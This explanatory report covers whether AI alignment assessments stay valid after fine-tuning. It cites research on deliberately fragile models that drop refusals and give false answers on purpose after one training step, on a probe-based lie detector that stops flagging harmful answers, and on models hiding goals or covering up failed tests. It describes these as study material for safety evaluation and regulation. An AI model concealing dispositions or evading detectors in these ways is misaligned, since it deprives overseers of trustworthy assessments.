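Two models that give the same answers can give different answers after the same training step, because their weights can differ. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6, so the two models give the same answer to every question. But a training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. A small step that lowers the output might turn 2 and 3 into 1.97 and 2.98, which multiply to 5.87. The same step would turn 1 and 6 into 0.94 and 5.99, which multiply to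 5.63.

A language model has billions of weights, which leaves much more room for this. Bakman and colleagues proved that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights. Two job applicants can also give identical answers and later react very differently to a divorce, but an investigator has at least some experience of how people react to divorce.

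The researchers then built fragile versions of two small language models and compared them with the ordinary versions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B before and after one training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples.

| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
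| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score for revealing private information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The trivia questions tested honesty, because the fragile model had started to give false answers on purpose. Its scores before the update would not have worried a tester.

The damage depended on the training examples. When the researchers updated the fragile Llama on math problems instead, it still gave safe answers to 92.3 percent of the harmful requests. A developer who repeated the tests after a trial update on math would have missed the problem.

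### What the proof leaves open

Bakman and colleagues deliberately made these models fragile, and they do not claim that ordinary training often has the same effect. Their work shows that such models can be made, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

Their definition is also very strict, because a single forbidden answer after a step of any size counts as a failure. The study's other model, the ordinary Mistral 7B, broke down after a step ten times as large as the one in the main experiment, which counts as a failure but is hardly a sign of a hidden disposition.

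The fragile language models did not perfectly match the ordinary ones, so more thorough testing might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to behave well on any fixed set of tests. This is a good reply if the developer is worried about sabotage, but it is less convincing for accidents, because an accidental weakness would probably affect some of the test questions too.

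The theorem also applies only to what a developer can learn before an update. Testers can still check the model again afterwards, although they cannot try every forbidden question.

### What happens to ordinary models

Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B on 400 harmless conversations, then scored their answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful help. The standard version's score barely changed, from .11 to .12, but one experimental version's score rose from .09 to .83.

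The researchers built the experimental version from a Llama whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had already been removed, then trained safety back in using signals from the model's internal activity. They suggest, but did not test, that this training changed the weights only slightly and that further training easily overrode the change. The .83 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a customer fine-tunes a standard model.

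Before the fine-tuning, the experimental version had looked safer than the standard one. When the researchers started the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, the experimental version scored .07 and the standard Llama scored .59. A customer who chose the experimental version because of those results and then fine-tuned it would have ended up with the more dangerous model. The standard version was not very robust either, and its score rose to .86 when 80 of the 400 conversations were harmful.

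Developers also retrain models repeatedly before release. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured safety in twelve versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from several training stages. The base model first learns from example answers, then from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards. One branch, Instruct, answers directly, while the other, Think, reasons at length first. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests.

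| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final version | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The first stage brought most of the improvement, and the second stage made both branches less safe. Someone who relied on Instruct's AILuminate result from after the first stage would have underestimated the final rate by half. These stages change a model far more than a typical customer's fine-tuning does, so the figures are weak evidence about small updates. The figures are also based on only one answer per request, graded by another AI model.

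A model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, turning thinking on raised the rate of unsafe answers from 31.7 to 40.8 percent. The rate also rose in the three other sizes, but by less. An assessment therefore applies to a particular set of weights run with particular settings.

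### Confidence after many updates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each update has a 2 percent chance of silently destroying a property that the developer cares about, such as honesty about its own mistakes. If the model certainly had the property to begin with, the losses are independent and nothing restores it, the chance that it survives 20 updates is

0.98^20 ≈ 67 percent

After 34 updates, the chance that the assessment still holds is about even. A developer who updates a model every week would reach that point in about eight months, even if no single update looked dangerous.

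The risks from successive updates may not be independent, given how differently the two versions of Llama reacted to the same conversations. If one model in ten has a 20 percent chance of losing the property at each update and the other nine never lose it, the first update still carries an average risk of 2 percent, but later updates add much less.

| Updates | Chance the property survives if every model is equally at risk | Chance if only one model in ten is at risk |
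|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |

In the second case, a developer learns a lot from the first few updates, because a model that is still aligned after them is probably one of the robust ones. Nobody has measured the risk per update, which must vary with the kind of training. The calculation is still a useful caution against relying on an assessment from 20 versions ago.

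### Testing again

The most direct way to check whether an assessment still holds is to repeat its tests on the retrained model. Suppose there is a 67 percent chance that a property survived retraining, and the test for it never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 80 percent of losses of that property, a pass raises the chance that it survived to 91 percent. If the test detects only half of losses, a pass raises it to 80 percent. If the test cannot measure the property, as with the absence of a well-hidden goal, a pass leaves the chance at 67 percent.

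Developers can also rehearse an update by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the kind of data that customers are likely to use, testing the copy and then discarding it. This would have exposed the experimental Llama, but it would have exposed the fragile one only if the developer had picked the right kind of data. A rehearsal should therefore include several kinds.

### Limiting the change or inspecting it

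Another approach is to limit how far the weights may move. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights within which a model provably keeps a stated property. For example, they might prove that a model stays at least 90 percent accurate as long as one weight is between 1.9 and 2.1 and another is between 2.8 and 3.3. If training then moves the first weight to 2.2, the developer sets it back to 2.1. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. It is consistent with Bakman and colleagues' theorem because it relies on the weights and not just the answers.

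The hard part is stating the property to certify. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognizing images and classifying hate speech, where they could measure accuracy on examples. Even there, the guarantee has a small chance of failing because it rests on a limited sample. To certify that a model never conceals its goals, somebody would first have to find a way to score concealment, which is the same problem that made the alignment assessment difficult. A region can also be so small that the model can learn almost nothing new inside it.

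Developers can also examine the change in the weights without running the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, subtract a trusted earlier version's weights from the new ones and compare the difference with the changes produced by known harmful and harmless training. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the resulting score ranked 760 fine-tuned versions almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples in their training data. The score stayed low when the model was trained to refuse the same harmful requests, so it reflects what the model learned to do and not just the topics it saw.

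This method could help a company that receives a modified model from a stranger, provided the company has the trusted earlier version. But it is designed to detect harmful training, so it would probably not have caught the experimental Llama, which lost its safety after training on data that really was harmless.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor the training data, the model before and after fine-tuning, and a set of tools. The auditor examined eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, it caught 56.2 percent of the malicious cases at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At those rates, if 1 in 100 fine-tunes were malicious, about 36 percent of the fine-tunes it flagged would be malicious.

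That result is fragile because it rests on only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one, the auditor caught only 6.2 percent of the malicious cases. The auditor used Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model might do better. But Egler and colleagues also found it hard to judge harmless fine-tunes that had slightly weakened a model's safety by accident, and those are the cases a well-meaning developer most needs to catch.

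### What the rules require after a change

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a developer releases one of the most advanced models and again before a significant update, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. Between these assessments, developers run lighter evaluations and monitor the model in use. They must also update their report on the model as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

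The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test each new model too. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, note an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, that judgment rests partly on comparable benchmark results. Similar scores are reasonable evidence of similar capabilities but weaker evidence of similar dispositions. The two versions of Llama show that such scores can reveal little about the next update.

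California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. How much a large developer must retest after modifying a model therefore depends mostly on what it committed to in its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting.

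METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA addressed when or how often to evaluate models. The frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named misalignment or loss of control among the threats they covered. A company could fully follow a framework of this kind and still not check whether an update had made its model less honest.

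Many people who modify models fall outside these rules. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Far more companies and individuals fine-tune models that somebody else built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that regulators might eventually require some of them to register, and to show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it. This would apply to those who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably risky.

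This would sensibly spare most small businesses, but someone who accidentally destroys a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless data would have no reason to think the duty applied. The original developer is better placed to find out which kinds of fine-tuning are risky and warn its customers.

### How aviation handles modifications

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Williams and colleagues explain that an aircraft design needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to change the design, for example by adding new wingtips to save fuel, must get a supplemental certificate by showing how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the wingtips are sound. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, strength or reliability, receive less scrutiny. A fundamental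 redesign may need a new type certificate.

Williams and colleagues propose that AI regulators copy these tiers, but regulators would have trouble deciding which tier an update belongs in. An engineer can calculate how a wingtip will affect an aircraft's balance before anyone flies it, but nobody can yet predict how an update will affect a model's honesty. The amount of training is an unreliable guide, since the fragile Llama failed after one training step on 32 examples, while the standard Llama withstood training on 400 conversations. For now, a developer has to test the updated model before calling the update minor.

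### A procedure for reassessment

The developer should first establish exactly which version of the model the old assessment covered. A product name is not enough to identify it. The record should include a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight does, along with the standing instructions, the tools the model could use and settings such as thinking mode. If any of these differ, the old assessment covered a different system.

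The next step is to classify the change by what the model was trained on and who trained it. The classification determines the minimum amount of the assessment to redo, and a bad result at any level should lead to a full reassessment.

| Change | Minimum to redo |
|---|---|
| Same weights, new settings, instructions or tools | Behavior tests under the new conditions |
| Fine-tuning on known, harmless data | All behavior tests, and a comparison of both versions' answers |
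| A new training stage, or any training that bears on honesty, refusals or goals | The whole assessment |
| Training by an outsider, or on unknown data | The whole assessment, and an inspection of the change in weights |

Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity need checking after any change to the weights. In the probe experiments, researchers trained a model against a fixed detector. The model kept giving harmful answers, but the detector stopped flagging them. A newly fitted detector could still detect them. Ordinary fine-tuning may degrade a detector less, but a developer can't assume so.

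The developer should also repeat the whole assessment after a fixed number of updates, because small risks add up even when each update seems harmless. If each update had a 2 percent chance of invalidating the assessment, confidence that it still holds would fall to about 90 percent after five updates.

Finally, the developer should treat what the old version said about itself as statements by a different model. If the old version denied having a hidden goal, that was at best weak evidence about the old version, and it is even weaker evidence about the retrained one. An admission is more useful, because if the old version admitted to covering up failed tests, the developer knows to look for the same behavior in the new version, even if the new version denies it.

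Asking a retrained model whether it has changed is unlikely to help, because it normally has no memory of being the old version. But a developer that has kept the old weights can ask both versions the same questions and investigate any differences in their answers. Identical answers are less informative, because retraining may have removed a disposition without changing how the model describes itself.
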